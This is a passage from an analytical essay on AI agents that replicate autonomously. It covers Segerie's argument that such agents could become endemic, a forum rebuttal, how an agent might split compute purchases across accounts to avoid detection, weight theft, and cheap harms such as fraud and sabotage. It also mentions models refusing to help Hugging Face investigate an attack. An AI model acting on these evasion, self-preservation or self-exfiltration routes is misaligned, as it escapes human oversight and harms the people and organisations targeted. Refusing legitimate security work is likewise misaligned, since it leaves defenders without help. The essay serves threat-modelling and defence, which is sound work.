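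An agent can wait easily, because a stored copy needs only disk space. The copy can outlast an investigation or a strict government, but it doesn't improve in storage, and other models keep improving. If the length of task that leading models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, an agent stored for a year would then face defenders and rivals with models that could handle tasks ten times as long as leading models could when it was stored.

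### Is replication dangerous in itself?

An agent that survives and copies itself isn't necessarily doing anything else harmful. Researchers have argued about how worrying this is on its own. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, called autonomous replication one of the main reasons for concern about AI and proposed a treaty to stop such systems from spreading.

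Segerie's argument starts from the break-even condition. If a chip rents for $1 an hour, an agent that can reliably earn that much can pay for itself and then for copies. Segerie expects the number of copies to level off eventually, but thinks they could become like an endemic virus and be very hard to remove. One surviving copy could start the process again, and anyone who had saved the model could relaunch it.

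The copies best at avoiding shutdown would tend to survive. Segerie argues that, over time, this selection would favour agents that protect themselves and compete with people for resources. Segerie put a 60% probability on an irreversible, gradual loss of control if agents could fully adapt and hide, and thought they might be able to replicate and adapt in six months to five years.

Selection requires the copies to differ, and exact copies of one model would all have the same weaknesses. For differences to arise, the copies would have to modify themselves or people would have to release different versions. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, reliable self-modification remains difficult, and attempts can damage an agent's existing abilities. This makes rapid evolution less likely in the near future, but a group of agents that lasted for years would have time to benefit from better methods.

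A forum commenter replying to Segerie's post took the opposite view, arguing that agents without sponsors would live on the fringes of society while people tried to find them. To remain important, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend serious money, they would attract police attention. The commenter conceded that superintelligent agents might manage all this, but thought agents of roughly human ability would be less dangerous than the millions of models that people deliberately put to work, some on very sensitive tasks. The commenter also argued that replication began as a benchmark, something easier to measure than other dangers, and that people later mistook it for a main threat.

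Another participant agreed that human defences would slow replication a lot, but worried about an agent whose only goal was to copy itself as much as possible. Such an agent would only have to earn enough to cover its costs, even if it fell behind the leading companies.

The two sides are partly talking about different harms. Agents that lag years behind the best models are unlikely to take over the world, but they could still commit a great deal of fraud, just as computer viruses cause expensive damage without being smarter than their victims.

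Agents on the fringes would matter more if governments tried to slow AI development, because the leading companies would stop pulling ahead while the agents could keep improving themselves. AI companies are easy to find because they have offices and employees, but agents running on a few dozen rented machines would be harder to find. Enforcing a slowdown would require a separate effort against them. Their small share of the world's chips would still limit them, so this is a reason to act before they spread, not to expect a slowdown to fail.

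The replies are right that sponsored models deserve more attention at present. The comparison of sponsored and unsponsored agents in the three tables suggests that sponsored models already have money, machines and access to sensitive systems. But a sponsored agent can become unsponsored. A model that steals its own weights from a company starts with whatever money and credentials it took, and may need very few of the steps in the first table.

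### Scale and notice

An agent can buy a $5 server without anyone thinking about it, but a much larger order involves a salesperson, a credit check and perhaps a visit. An agent that needs a lot might therefore try to split the purchase into small orders.

Suppose the agent wants 1,000 chips and rents them as 125 machines with eight chips each, through separate accounts. Each account has a 0.5% chance of discovery each month. If investigators can't link the accounts, the agent will lose about seven machines in a year, which it can easily replace. If finding one account exposes them all, the agent has about a one in 1,800 chance of keeping the whole set for a year. Splitting a purchase only helps if the pieces remain unconnected, which is harder when they have to work together, share money or follow the same instructions.

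A factory or a café can't be split across several addresses, so an agent without a sponsor is least likely to succeed in hiding large physical projects. A state or a large company might not need to hide them, because a big order from a big organisation looks normal. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave military AI out of their analysis, so their reassurance doesn't cover the sponsors with the most resources.

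Many harms require very little money or material. The hacking campaign that got into more than 100 companies cost about $5,000, and criminals used a fake video call to steal $25 million from one company. An agent could commit blackmail or sabotage its sponsor's software without buying anything. In biology, the amount of material needed is also a poor guide to danger because it can be small.

Limiting the agent's purchases does little to prevent harms like these, so the protection has to be at the target. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for such protection against phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, but email filters, secure browsers and staff training work regardless of who wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI often helps defenders more than attackers,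 because defenders can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems first.

That advantage depends on defenders acting on what they find and having access to good models. Some of those models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July attack. A small business with no security staff may not look at its alerts.
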